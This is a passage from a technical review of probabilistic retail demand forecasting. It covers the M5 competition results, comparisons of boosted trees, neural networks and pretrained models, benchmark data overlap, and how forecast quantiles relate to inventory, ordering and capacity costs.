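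The error measure was the competition's weighted squared error for point forecasts, where lower is better. Averaging the group versions reduced the error of the pretrained model Chronos from 2.44 to 2.21 and that of TEMPO, another pretrained model, from 0.97 to 0.91. Both remained far behind the LightGBM solution that won the competition, which had an error of 0.523. The best combination contained no pretrained model. It averaged the LightGBM solution with PatchTST, a Transformer network, and had an error of 0.499, 4.6% lower than LightGBM alone. PatchTST improved the average even though its own error was at best 0.621, presumably because its errors differed from LightGBM's.

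Most of that gain was in the totals. The error for total sales across all stores fell by 27%, from 0.201 to 0.146, but the error for individual products in individual stores fell by only 0.9%, from 0.884 to 0.876. This kind of combination may therefore help much more with setting warehouse capacity than with refilling shelves. Yang, Cao and Liu scored only point forecasts, so their results don't show whether it would also improve the upper quantiles that determine safety stock.

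## How the methods compared in the M5 competition and since

In the 2020 M5 Uncertainty competition, 909 teams forecast quantiles of Walmart's sales. Several of the studies described above reuse the competition's data, and developers still use it to test newer models.

### The contest

The data cover the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores across three US states from 2011 to 2016. Adding up these sales by department, category, store and state produces 42,840 series at twelve aggregation levels, from one product in one store to the total for all ten stores. Most of the series are intermittent, according to the organisers' page (University of Nicosia, *M5 competition*).

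Entrants forecast nine quantiles of each series for each of the next 28 days. According to *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), these were the median and the two ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals, so the lowest level was 0.005 and the highest 0.995. The score was the scaled pinball loss, weighted by revenue within each of the twelve aggregation levels and equally across them.

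Because the aggregation levels have equal weights, the score depends mostly on totals. The nine highest levels, from total sales down to sales by department in each store, contain only 154 series but make up three quarters of the score. The 30,490 product-store series, which planners need for restocking shelves, make up one twelfth.

### How the leading teams built their quantiles

According to Lokad, the winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, used the boosted-tree library LightGBM. The team trained the trees directly on the pinball loss, with separate models for each aggregation level and quantile. Direct quantile regression suits the product-store level because the data there cover about 55 million product-store-days. Roughly 275,000 of these lie above the 0.995 quantile, so even that quantile has plenty of examples.

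Total sales form a single series of about 1,900 days, of which only nine or ten lie above the 0.995 quantile. With so little data, a tree can memorise individual days by their exact feature values. Unofficial Japanese notes on the leading entries, *Uncertainty 上位の解法* ("solutions of the top Uncertainty entries"), describe a remedy called range blending. The forecaster shifts the target and all features on the same scale together, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 or 1.1. The relationship between recent and future sales stays the same, but the trees can no longer isolate a day by its sales figure.

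The third-placed team blended boosted trees and neural networks. According to the same notes, it summed its product-store point forecasts for M5 Accuracy to get a central forecast at every aggregation level, then predicted coefficients to multiply this forecast by to get the other quantiles. For example, if the central forecast for a store is 4,000 units and the coefficient for the 0.975 quantile is 1.15, that quantile is 4,600 units.

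This shortcut works better for totals than for slow sellers, whose median is often zero even though their mean is positive.

*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes the sixth-placed entry as a purely statistical method, with no machine learning, designed mainly for product-store sales. It used a state-space model, which tracks a hidden level of demand that changes over time, and drew daily sales from a negative binomial distribution around that level. The team took the quantiles from simulated sample paths. The entry came first at the product-store level, the one relevant to store replenishment, but finished sixth overall because of how the contest weighted the aggregation levels.

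### Where the entries differed most

In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared leading entries with three other methods at the product-store level. Two were neural networks, DeepAR and MQCNN (the convolutional version of MQ-RNN). The third was the level set forecaster, which they added to DRFAM-PP's winning point forecasts from M5 Accuracy. The six researchers ran the comparison after the contest had ended, and five of them worked at Amazon, which had developed all three methods.

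The table shows their weighted quantile loss, which divides the total loss by total sales instead of scaling each series separately. Lower values are better. The last column averages the loss over all nine quantile levels.

| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.995 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
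| MQCNN | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |
| Third place | 0.747 | 0.695 | 0.193 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| Accuracy winner with level set forecaster | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.356 |
| Runner-up | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.197 | 0.077 | 0.357 |
| DeepAR, default output | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |

The methods are closest at the median and furthest apart in the upper tail. DeepAR with a negative binomial output had a loss 1% higher than the winner's at the median, 11% higher at the 0.975 level and 35% higher at 0.995. These two upper levels make up only 8% of the winner's total loss, but 38% to 44% of the gap between the winner and each of this DeepAR model, MQCNN and the level set forecaster. The runner-up forecast the median better than the winner but had a 40% higher loss at the 0.995 level. For a retailer with a high service target, the differences between these methods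 would therefore be much larger than the differences in average loss.

DeepAR's two results differ only in the assumed distribution. The default Student-t distribution is continuous, symmetric and often has very long tails, which probably made the upper quantiles far too high for products that sell one or two units a day. Switching to the negative binomial cut the average loss by 21%, enough to beat the second- and third-placed entries at this aggregation level.

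Januschowski and colleagues argue that this sensitivity partly explains why trees did so well. Boosted-tree libraries work well with default settings, handle missing values and do not need inputs on a common scale. The leading teams left the algorithms unchanged and spent their time on features, tuning, validation and averaging models. They mostly ignored research on reconciling forecasts across a hierarchy. Januschowski and colleagues also note that Amazon had replaced random forests with neural networks for its hardest retail forecasts, but only after intense research.

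A contest also gives entrants a reason to submit risky forecasts that will do either very well or badly, because they gain little from finishing 20th instead of 50th. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, warns that some high places may therefore reflect luck over one 28-day test, but doubts that luck alone explains the consistently strong results of boosted trees.

### Simple benchmarks at the product-store level

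The organisers' benchmarks derived quantiles from a normal distribution, which fits slow sellers poorly. Kolassa reran the analysis with six benchmarks for whole-number sales. The simplest took the quantiles of each product's entire sales history. Another took them separately for each weekday, so the forecast for a Saturday used only past Saturdays. The other four fitted a count distribution to each history. The table shows the weighted scaled pinball loss for five of the six.

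| Benchmark | Total sales | Department in one store | Product in one store | Average of twelve levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past quantiles by weekday | 0.507 | 0.439 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Past quantiles | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 3.034 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 1.236 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 1.074 | 0.808 | 0.327 | 0.798 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.813 | 0.360 | 0.813 |

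At the product-store level, the weekday quantiles scored 0.310, close to the scores of many of the top 50 entries. They need no model, prices or data from other products. The 0.310 can't be compared with the winner's 0.336 in the previous table because the two measures scale losses differently.

The same benchmark, weekday quantiles, failed for totals. Its scaled pinball loss for total sales was three times 0.165, the expected loss of a perfect forecast over the nine quantile levels when demand is independent and normally distributed. Quantiles of a five-year history ignore growth and season, which explain much of the variation in a total but little of the variation in a product that sells once or twice a day. Poisson distributions failed because they are too narrow for large numbers. With a mean of 40,000 units a day, the standard deviation is only 200. Kolassa suspects that numerical problems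 caused the very poor negative binomial results.

Some simple methods do better than these benchmarks, even for single products. Kolassa points out that the organisers' ARIMA benchmark seems to have beaten them at the product-store level despite using a normal distribution, and concludes that following changes in sales over time may matter more than using a count distribution. Ziel's results fit this explanation. His Poisson model, whose mean depended on recent sales and weekday, beat ARIMA, while a Poisson model with a fixed mean was the worst of Kolassa's six benchmarks at this level.

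Simple methods were also hard to beat in the Accuracy contest. Only 7.5% of teams outperformed a benchmark that applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series and summed the forecasts for higher levels. The winning method had a smaller squared error than this benchmark on only 58.5% of series.

### Few promotions and no stock records

Kolassa suspects that simple methods did so well because Walmart keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes its past sales a good guide to future sales. Most other retailers rely on promotions, which change both the mean and the spread of demand, so a forecast based only on quantiles of past Saturdays' sales would not account for a half-price offer next Saturday.

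Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*. They trained LightGBM on M5 and on sales from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain that sold 55% of its soft drinks on a deal. They then replaced the planned prices with regular prices and measured how much the product-store forecasts got worse. The scaled squared error rose by 0.001 on M5, from a base of 0.858, and by 0.168 on Dominick's soft drinks, from a base of 0.570. M5 accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a method forecasts sales in promotion weeks, when a wrong quantile is most expensive for many grocers.

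Iyer and Dabbeeru also note that M5 has no stock records, so forecasters can't correct the data for stockouts with a method such as Powell's. The competition therefore rewarded accurate forecasts of sales, which differ from demand most in the upper quantiles.

### Pretrained models on retail data

Pretrained models became widely available after the contest. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared several with LightGBM on M5 and three other public data sets: Dominick's, the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, and a set of breakfast products called Breakfast at the Frat. They also tested what they call a world model, a neural network that summarises the state of each product and updates it each period using the planned prices and promotions. They tuned LightGBM and the world model on each data set but used the pretrained models as published.

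The table shows the weighted squared error used in the M5 Accuracy competition, averaged over all aggregation levels. Lower scores are better. The forecasts cover 28 days for M5 and Favorita and eight weeks for the breakfast products. The M5 windows ran from November 2015 to February 2016, so the scores are not comparable with those from the competition.

| Method | M5 | Favorita | Breakfast products |
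|---|---|---|---|
| Average of LightGBM and world model | 0.658 | 0.403 | 0.469 |
| LightGBM | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.494 |
| World model | 0.709 | 0.428 | 0.490 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.964 | 0.518 | 0.691 |
| TimesFM 2.5 with planned promotions | 0.982 | 0.501 | 0.482 |
| Timestral | 0.988 | 0.548 | 0.685 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.184 | 0.595 | 0.722 |
| Repeat of last season's sales | 1.146 | 0.662 | 1.038 |

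On M5, every pretrained model was far behind LightGBM, and Chronos-Bolt was slightly worse than repeating past sales. The original Chronos also did far worse than LightGBM in the M5 test by Yang, Cao and Liu. The gap between the pretrained models and LightGBM was much smaller on the breakfast products, where TimesFM, when given the planned promotions, beat both LightGBM and the world model. Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026, was unreliable when it received the planned prices. Its error on Dominick's painkillers was 13.9, compared with 0.70 for LightGBM, because a few extreme upper quantiles distorted its average.

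Much of the weakness on M5 is in the totals. Adding TimesFM to the average of LightGBM and the world model slightly reduced the error of the product-store forecasts, from 0.836 to 0.832, but raised the error over all aggregation levels from 0.658 to 0.729. A bias that hardly matters for one product adds up over 30,490 series. Chronos-Bolt's point forecast in this study was the mean of its nine quantiles. The highest of these is 0.9, so the mean leaves out the days with the highest sales and will usually be too low for a slow seller.

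Over a full year, the pretrained models did even worse on M5. TimesFM had an error of 1.708 and Chronos-Bolt 1.843, compared with 1.064 for repeating last year's sales and 0.839 for LightGBM.

*FAME* (2026) tests a more selective use of a pretrained model, Chronos. It chooses forecasting methods for each series based on how predictable it is. On M5, adding Chronos to the available methods cut absolute error, as a fraction of total sales, to 0.230 from 0.234. On Favorita the error fell by a similar proportion, to 0.165 from 0.168. FAME used Chronos for only 9% of the series on M5 and 11% on Favorita.

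### Sale days and zero sales

For slow sellers, a planner may only want to know on which days a product is likely to sell. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested whether the point forecasts of twelve pretrained models could rank the days of a 64-day window by the chance of a sale. They compared the models with a simple reference, such as the share of past Saturdays with a sale. Their ranking score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

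On 5,979 slow-moving M5 series, the reference scored only 0.043, so this method could barely predict sale days from past sales. The median pretrained model scored 0.005 lower than the reference, and the best scored 0.013 higher. The pretrained models did poorly partly because seven of them report the median, which is often zero for such products. Ranking the days by the average of a model's quantiles worked better for most of these seven. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations beat their point forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons across five data sets, so the models contain information about sale days that is missing from their published forecasts.

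Newer methods also estimate the probability of zero sales poorly. Iyer and Dabbeeru built predictive distributions by adding past errors to the point forecasts of LightGBM, the world model and their average. On M5, the squared error of their forecast probability of zero sales was between 0.326 and 0.334. Using each product's share of zero-sale days over the previous year as the forecast gave 0.195. The distributions were also too narrow for store totals, the level that matters for staffing. Across all the data sets, their 80% intervals covered about 79% of outcomes for single products in single stores, but only 65% to 68% for whole stores.

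### A benchmark on which pretrained models win

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about pretrained models. Their benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, of which 20 are from retail and three use M5 at daily, weekly and monthly frequency. They compared each model's scaled pinball loss over the quantile levels 0.1 to 0.9 with that of a forecast that repeats the last season.

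Chronos-2 reduced the loss by 47.3% on average, TimesFM 2.5 by 42.2%, Chronos-Bolt by 38.9%, DeepAR by 29.1% and LightGBM by 21.0%. Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 3 seconds for LightGBM and 829 seconds for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. *TimeRSI* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to deploy pretrained models, has since ranked first on all four of the benchmark's measures. It reduced the weighted quantile loss by 55.8%, but this measure gives more weight to large series, so the figure is not comparable with Chronos-2's 47.3%.

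The contrast with the M5 results has several likely causes. Only a fifth of the tasks are from retail, and many of the others have few series, which gives LightGBM little data to learn from. Shchur and colleagues also ran LightGBM recursively and searched only over preprocessing options, whereas M5 teams spent months on features and tuning. Relative to Chronos-2, LightGBM did worse on quantiles than on point forecasts. Chronos-2's loss was 33% lower for quantiles and 18% lower for point forecasts. Finally, the benchmark doesn't test forecasts summed across products, which the pretrained models did badly on M5.

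For a retailer with little time or data, Chronos-2 may therefore be a better starting point than a quickly built LightGBM model. The benchmark doesn't score quantiles above 0.9, so it can't show whether Chronos-2 is better for stock decisions at high service levels. Chronos-2 also benefits from information that changes over time, such as future prices and promotions. On the 42 tasks that include such information, it reduced the loss by 47.0% with it and by 40.9% without it.

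### Public data in the training set

The M5 sales data have been public since 2020, including the days that entrants had to forecast, so a pretrained model that was trained on them could reproduce those sales instead of forecasting them. Even a model trained only on the earlier sales is being tested on products that were in its training data.

Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap between their training data and the benchmark. The overlap is 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, a Salesforce model, 10% for TimesFM 2.5 and zero for Chronos-2. For overlapping tasks, they replace the model's score with Chronos-Bolt's. They also dropped the ten tasks that overlapped with the training data of any model other than Moirai-2.0, and the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

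This check depends on developers' honesty and on a narrow definition of overlap. A data set counts as overlapping only if the developer trained on it at the same frequency, so a model trained on daily M5 sales can still count as untrained on weekly M5 sales, which are sums of the same numbers. Shchur and colleagues consider automatic detection of overlap an open research problem.

Overlap between the training and test data would make a pretrained model look better than it is, so it can't explain the poor results on M5, though it does make the favourable ones less convincing. Sales data that a retailer has never published provide a cleaner test, because no developer could have trained on them. Forecasts recorded before the sales happen are safer still, but the planner has to wait weeks or months for the results.

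## Whether better quantiles make better decisions

The M5 competition ranked forecasts by scaled pinball loss, and most later comparisons use similar scores. Planners, however, pay for leftover stock, empty shelves, deliveries and changes of plan. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) note in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* that the link between forecast errors and inventory results is often nonlinear.

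### Where score and cost coincide

In the single-period newsvendor problem, the cost for one product is proportional to the pinball loss at the critical ratio, so a method with a 10% lower loss at that quantile level has a 10% lower cost. But when the loss is averaged over nine levels, or over products with different unit costs, a method with a lower average loss can have a higher cost.

Real ordering also breaks the assumptions behind this result. Stock carries over, so a shop with 45 units on the shelf orders nothing whether the forecast quantile is 30 or 40. Deliveries follow a schedule, so the shop needs a quantile of total demand over several days, and daily scores do not measure the accuracy of that quantile. When unmet demand is lost, even that quantile may not be the best stock level.

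Fixed order costs change the right quantile level. Suppose a product sells ten units a day, each delivery costs 20, holding a unit costs 0.10 a day and each unit short costs 9. With daily orders, the shop should accept a shortage on about 1.1% of days (0.10/9), so the right level is 0.989. If the shop instead uses the standard formula for balancing delivery and holding costs, √(2 × 10 × 20/0.10), it orders 63 units at a time, enough for about six days. An extra unit of safety stock then costs 0.63 to hold per delivery cycle and saves 9 only if stock would otherwise run out. It is worth holding if the probability of running out during the cycle is above 0.63/9, or 7%, so the right level falls to 0.93.

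Limited capacity has a similar effect. If a lorry can't carry the best quantity of every product, each unit of space has a value λ, and the best quantile level for a product falls from cu/(cu + co) to (cu − λ)/(cu + co). With cu = 9, co = 1 and λ = 2, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Because λ depends on the forecasts for everything on the lorry, a forecast error for one product changes the orders for the others.

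### Pack sizes and promotions

Kolassa usually finds that better retail forecasts have a surprisingly small effect on stock, and gives pack sizes as a reason. At one European retailer, shops could order only 168 of 929 products singly. Packs of twelve accounted for 381 products and packs of six for 159, and the largest packs held 100 units.

Suppose a shop sells three units of a product in a week and orders it in packs of eight. A forecast of four is closer to actual sales than a forecast of six, but both lead to the same order: one pack if the shelf is empty, and nothing if the shop has six units on hand. Such small numbers are typical. In Kolassa's six benchmarks for M5, between 73% and 90% of the 0.975 quantile forecasts were six units or fewer.

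The argument is weaker for persistent errors. With four or five units on hand, the forecast of six triggers an order and the forecast of four does not. A forecast that is always two units higher therefore changes only some orders, but it changes each of those by a whole pack, so average stock still rises by about two units.

Ordering in packs changes the decision for the slow seller from the first section, which has weekly demand of 0 to 4 units and unit costs of 9 and 1. If the shop can order singly, the best stock is the 0.9 quantile, 3 units, which costs 2.30 a week. Suppose instead that the shop must order in packs of eight, which arrive immediately, and that customers wait for missing units. If the shop orders whenever stock is below r, stock at the start of a week is equally likely to be any number from r to r + 7.

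| Order a pack when stock is below | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly cost | 4.80 | 4.30 | 4.61 | 5.36 | 6.30 |

The cheapest rule is to wait until the shelf is empty before ordering. Ordering whenever stock is below the 0.9 quantile costs 25% more, even with a perfect forecast. Ordering one unit too early adds 7% to the cost and ordering one unit too late adds 12%, both less than the 22% added by stocking one unit too many or too few when the shop can order single units.

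Kolassa points out that accuracy matters more during promotions, because the quantities are much larger than a pack. For a product in packs of twelve, 0.9 quantiles of 120 and 160 units mean orders of 10 and 14 packs. Customers are particularly annoyed when a promoted item is missing, and leftover promotional stock can fill the shelves for a long time. M5 has few promotions, so simulations based on its data probably understate the value of good forecasts to most grocers.

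### Inventory simulations on M5 data

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) simulated order-up-to policies on the M5 data with holding, ordering and lost-sales costs. It compared quantile forecasts from popular methods across different policy settings and types of demand. Accuracy mattered more when holding costs were about equal to lost-sales costs, or higher. When lost sales cost more, as is usual in retail, the most accurate method was not always preferable, especially for intermittent products with short review periods and lead times.

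This is plausible for scores that average over the whole distribution, because they give little weight to the upper quantiles, which matter most when shortages are expensive. In an earlier simulation on the same data, *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023) found that more accurate forecasts generally reduced inventory costs, but that optimising the ordering policy could reduce them further. The pack-size example shows how this can happen.

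*Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) compares seven methods on one food department in Walmart's Californian stores. Each day's order equalled the point forecast, each leftover unit cost 1 and each missing unit cost 5. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network, had the smallest root mean squared error (2.207, against 2.260 for a temporal convolutional network), but the convolutional network had the lowest daily cost (3.674, against 3.704 for the LSTM).

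The reason is that the convolutional network's forecasts were slightly too high, which saves money when shortages are expensive and the planner adds no buffer. With these unit costs, the daily cost is the mean absolute error plus four times the average shortage, so the reported figures imply an average shortage of 0.595 units and an average surplus of 0.698 for the network. Its forecasts were therefore about 0.10 units too high on average, or 6% of average sales, while the LSTM's were only 0.01 too high. At a shortage cost of 2, the LSTM was cheaper, at 1.858 against 1.888.

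The study is weak evidence about quantiles because its orders aimed at average demand, although the critical ratio at a shortage cost of 5 is 0.83. Even the best method left 37% of demand unserved. A planner would gain far more by ordering a higher quantile than by switching from one network to the other. Marik and colleagues also describe a supply network in which a distribution centre supplies the stores, and argue that errors at the centre spread to every store, but they report costs only for the single-stage system.

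### Choosing weights by accuracy and cost

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, used predictive distributions and set stock at the quantile for the critical ratio. They pooled four methods for count data: two that resample past demand, a Poisson model and a negative binomial model. They chose the pool's weights in several ways:

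- Accuracy weights minimise the CRPS for whole-number demand on a recent validation period.
- Cost weights minimise the newsvendor cost on the same period.
- Compromise weights consider both. A genetic algorithm finds the weights for which neither measure can improve without worsening the other. From these, the researchers take the weights closest to the best value of each measure.

They tested the combinations on 28 days of sales for 28,903 Walmart series and six months of demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force parts. The holding cost was always 1 per unit. The table shows the resulting costs, with the cheapest of the four single methods in the last column.

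| Data and shortage cost | Equal weights | Accuracy weights | Cost weights | Compromise | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Walmart, 9 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| Walmart, 19 | 124.5 | 124.9 | 121.6 | 122.3 | 129.1 |
| Air Force, 4 | 35.5 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Air Force, 9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| Air Force, 19 | 132.7 | 132.5 | 135.9 | 134.4 | 135.1 |

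On the Walmart data, cost weights saved at most 2.6% compared with accuracy weights, and their predictive distribution was much worse, with a CRPS of 1.75 against 1.16 at a shortage cost of 19. The compromise was almost as cheap and had a CRPS of 1.14, so optimising only for cost saved very little more.

Accuracy and low cost conflicted most for spare parts with a low shortage cost. The accuracy weights gave the best CRPS of any method, 1.54, but led to costs 18% higher than the cheapest method, whose CRPS was 1.81. The cheapest method held almost no stock, which is the right decision for a typical part because its 0.8 quantile of demand is zero. At a shortage cost of 19, the critical ratio is 0.95, and the most accurate combination was also the cheapest.

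Theodorou and colleagues found a different pattern, in which accuracy mattered less as lost sales became more expensive. The effect of this expense probably depends on whether the critical ratio lies above or below the share of periods without demand. Wang and colleagues also treat each period separately, so leftover parts have no value in the next month. Their data are sparse, and six months of them contain few orders. Their results changed little when the true shortage cost was up to 20% higher or lower than planned.

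### When the least accurate forecasts serve customers best

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found a much stronger conflict at a spare-parts operator whose customers count an order as served only if every part in it is available. They tested 38 forecasting methods on 81 months of demand, with zero demand in 70% of them, and replayed 20,330 real orders. They set the stock target for every method with the textbook safety-stock formula and the same safety factor. The target covers seven months of demand because the lead time is six months and stock is reviewed monthly.

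The table compares some of the methods. It gives the absolute error of the six-month total relative to that of a simple average of the last three months, and stock relative to that under the naive forecast.

| Method | Error | Orders complete | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive forecast | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
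| Moirai | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Croston's method forecasts order size and the time between orders separately, and ADIDA forecasts from demand added up over longer periods. Both forecast too high on average. The formula multiplies this excess by seven, and the result acts as extra safety stock. Across all 38 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and completed orders was −0.555.

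The choice of error measure explains part of this. Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. For sparse demand, the median is well below the mean, so forecasts that lead to low stock score well. When Chin and colleagues used the lowest-cost safety factor for each method, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. For M5 retail sales, using the availability of individual products as the measure, the correlation was positive, at 0.36.

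The share of orders completed depends on which parts are in stock as well as on the total amount. Moirai and Croston's method held nearly the same amount of stock, but Moirai completed 72% of orders and Croston's method 86%. A planner should therefore compare methods at equal total stock, or at the cheapest safety factor for each.

Chin and colleagues also reduced the bias of Chronos-2 without retraining it. The model rescales each series by its mean and standard deviation, and months without demand lower both. Calculating both from only the months with demand increased the forecast error from 0.83 to 0.95, but also increased the share of complete orders from 54% to 63%.

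### Estimating the distribution first or training on cost

These results raise the question of whether to train models on the cost of the decision instead of on forecast accuracy. In the usual approach, the forecaster estimates a distribution and the planner reads the stock level from it. Decision-focused training instead chooses the model's parameters to minimise the cost that decisions based on its forecasts would have caused in the past.

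Decision-focused training can help when a model has the wrong shape. Suppose demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, but the model assumes a standard deviation of 20 and estimates only the mean. Each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1. Estimating the mean first and then choosing the stock gives a mean of 100 and a stock of 125.6, which covers demand 74% of the time and costs 26% more than the best stock of 151.3. Decision-focused training sets the model's mean to 125.6 because that makes the stock 151.3. But if the two unit costs become equal, the best stock is 100, and the model would recommend its median of 125.6.

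If the model has the right shape, estimating first uses the data better because every observation helps to locate the quantile. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* that decision-focused training has an advantage when the model is wrong, but estimating first can be better when the model is nearly right.

Simulations of the newsvendor problem support this. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) simulated five products whose demand was normal with a variance of 1, and fitted models whose assumed variances ranged from correct to badly wrong. Estimating first was best when the model was nearly correct, and the ranking of the methods gradually reversed as the assumed variances became worse. A third approach assumes no distribution and picks the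 stock level that would have cost the least in the past. In experiments from *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), estimating first had the lowest extra cost when the model was slightly wrong, decision-focused training when it was moderately wrong, and the third approach when it was severely wrong.

For the basic newsvendor problem, quantile regression at the critical ratio is already decision-focused training, because its loss is proportional to the cost. Some of the reported gains from decision-focused training come from comparing it with forecasts of the mean.

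Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023), in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, trained models to minimize a simulated total of holding costs, stockout costs and a penalty for variable orders. They used 334 monthly industrial series and 90,193 daily series from the grocer Favorita. Compared with training on squared error, this reduced cost by up to 54%, with the largest reduction when the holding cost per unit was ten times the stockout cost. With equal unit costs, the LSTM's costs fell by 8% to 9% on Favorita but rose by about 10% on the industrial series.

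Their simulation sets safety stock to zero, so the models trained on squared error ordered for average demand regardless of holding and stockout costs. Stock in each period equals the forecast of lead-time demand minus actual lead-time demand, so these costs are proportional to the forecast's pinball loss at the critical ratio. Apart from the penalty for variable orders, their method is quantile regression on lead-time demand. The 54% measures the value of forecasting the right quantile, and a planner can also get that quantile from a good predictive distribution.

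Direct training is easier to justify when no simple formula gives the best order. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) cites work on lost sales, perishable goods and orders split between two suppliers, in which a model produces the order itself. Such a model is less flexible because it serves one decision under one set of costs, whereas a single predictive distribution can guide store orders, staffing and purchasing budgets.

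Separating forecasting from ordering can also work well when results are judged on cost. The VN2 Inventory Planning Competition scored entrants on lost sales and holding costs, with weekly orders that took two weeks to arrive. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry, which used one model to forecast demand for all products. A separate rule then projected each product's stock to the delivery week and ordered up to a target that depended on the costs.

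### Capacity buffers

Capacity decisions use the same quantiles, but planners can check them better when the decision recurs often. Electricity reserves are a favourable case. European Union rules from 2017 require grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover shortfalls at least 99% of the time, based on at least a year of records. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so about 350 of them lie above the 0.99 quantile. Operators must also be able to replace the largest single source that could fail, but a year of records may not include such a failure.

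A factory that needs two years to add a production line has far less evidence for checking its forecasts. Ten years of records contain only five separate two-year outcomes. Even with ten independent outcomes, there is a 35% chance that demand never exceeds a correct 0.9 quantile. A forecast that covers demand only 75% of the time has a 24% chance of missing at most once in ten outcomes, so it would often look like a correct 0.9 quantile.

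Capacity also comes in large steps, which makes precise quantiles less important. Suppose weekly demand two years ahead is normal with a mean of 2,000 units and a standard deviation of 300, and each machine makes 500 units a week. The 0.9 quantile is 2,384, or 4.8 machines. Rounding up to five happens to be right here, but it is better to calculate how much each machine would be used. On average, the fifth machine would make 114 units a week and the sixth only 6.

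If each unit of capacity costs C whether or not the factory uses it, and each unit sold earns m before that cost, the critical ratio is 1 − C/m. The fifth machine pays for itself if 114 × m exceeds 500 × C, which requires a critical ratio above 0.77. The sixth requires a ratio above 0.99. Five machines are the cheapest choice for ratios between 0.77 and 0.99, and a small forecast error does not change the decision. An error large enough to change it is expensive, because the firm can't return a machine as easily as it can skip an order.

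When products share capacity, total demand matters more than demand for each product, so a planner should check interval coverage on the total. Iyer and Dabbeeru's intervals were about right for single products but much too narrow for whole stores.

### Forecasts that jump between updates

Planners usually update their forecasts several times before an order arrives. If the quantiles jump at each update, the firm pays for extra orders, cancellations and changed production schedules. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney made this point in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (2019), which simulated order-up-to policies on the 334 industrial series. They argue that a firm should use a steadier but less accurate forecast if it lowers costs. In the simulation, methods that combined several forecasts performed best, and repeating the latest value was among the worst.

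Van Belle and colleagues isolated the effect by simulating a newsvendor over 10,000 periods. The newsvendor could order three periods ahead and revise the order twice, with extra units and cancellations costing more at the second revision than at the first. The two forecasters available had almost identical CRPS at every horizon. One started too high or too low and moved steadily towards the truth, while the other switched between too high and too low. Profits were 0.8% to 3.5% higher with the steady forecaster. When the newsvendor waited until the last moment to order, both forecasters led to the same profits, but these were 7% to 20% lower than with early orders.

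Van Belle and colleagues' training penalty reduces changes between successive forecasts with little loss of accuracy. On M5 sales added up across stores, it reduced these changes by 65% while worsening the CRPS by 1%. A simpler method needs no retraining and averages each new quantile forecast with the previous one for the same period. In one version, this halved the changes and worsened the CRPS by 0.6%. These tests did not measure what the changes cost.

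Retraining a model less often is another option. Zanotti (2025), in *On the stability of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models on M5 and on weekly sales of 15,053 products from American online sellers. On M5, less frequent retraining hardly affected the stability of the quantiles. On the online sales, the models could go about ten weeks without retraining before their quantiles became less stable. Averages of several models varied less with the retraining schedule than most single models.

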